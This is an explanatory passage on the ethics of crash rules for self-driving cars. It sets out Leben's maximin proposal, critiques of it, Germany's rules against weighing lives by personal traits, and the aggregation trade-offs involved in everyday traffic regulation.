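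The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a maximin rule for self-driving cars in 2017. The car estimates each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance of survival is highest. It breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest chances, as leximin does. This rule can give very bad results, as the following figures show.

| | Passenger survives | Each of nine pedestrians survives | Lowest chance | Average number of deaths |
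|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car goes straight | 99% | 20% | 20% | 7.21 |
| The car swerves | 15% | 100% | 15% | 0.85 |

Under Leben's rule, the car goes straight ahead, because 20% is more than 15%. Geoff Keeling argued in 2018 that we should reject this answer, partly because it gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. In this example, going straight improves the worst-off person's chance by five percentage points but leads to more than six additional deaths on average.

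A follower of Leben could say that a rule for every car on the road is more like the institutions Rawls discussed than a bystander's choice is. But then it seems natural to apply maximin to people's prospects under the rule, as Rawls did for society, rather than to each crash. If one such crash happens each year in a city of a million, and everyone is equally likely to be in each position, each person's yearly risk of death is 7.2 in a million if cars go straight and 0.85 in a million if they swerve. Under maximin applied to these prospects, the car should swerve.

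Germany has rejected part of this approach. In 2017 a government ethics commission said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, but that programming them to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

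The German rule resembles a veil placed over the car instead of the chooser. A chooser behind the usual veil knows the ages of the people in the road but not her own, and if she cares about years of life, she will want the car to spare a 25-year-old rather than a 65-year-old. The German rule forbids the car from acting on that preference. It may also be hard to reconcile with Leben's rule, because an older person is more likely to die in the same collision, and a car that uses age to estimate survival is using a personal characteristic.

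A rule based on survival estimates can also discourage safe behaviour. If a cyclist with a helmet has a 70% chance of surviving a collision and one without has a 40% chance, Leben's rule steers the car towards the cyclist with the helmet. That might be sensible in one emergency, but if cyclists knew the rule, they would have a reason not to wear helmets.

Emergencies are a small part of driving. Cars also need rules about how fast to pass a school and how much room to leave a cyclist. These rules trade small benefits to many people against a risk of death to a few. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that we can regulate risky conduct only by principles that allow such trade-offs. Suppose slowing cars would add a minute a day to a million passengers' travel and save ten pedestrians a year. If you compare only the strongest complaints after the fact, a death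 always outweighs a minute, and you have to keep slowing the cars until nobody dies. If you compare people's prospects instead, someone who both rides and walks may accept the risk to save time, but someone who walks everywhere bears the risk and saves no time.
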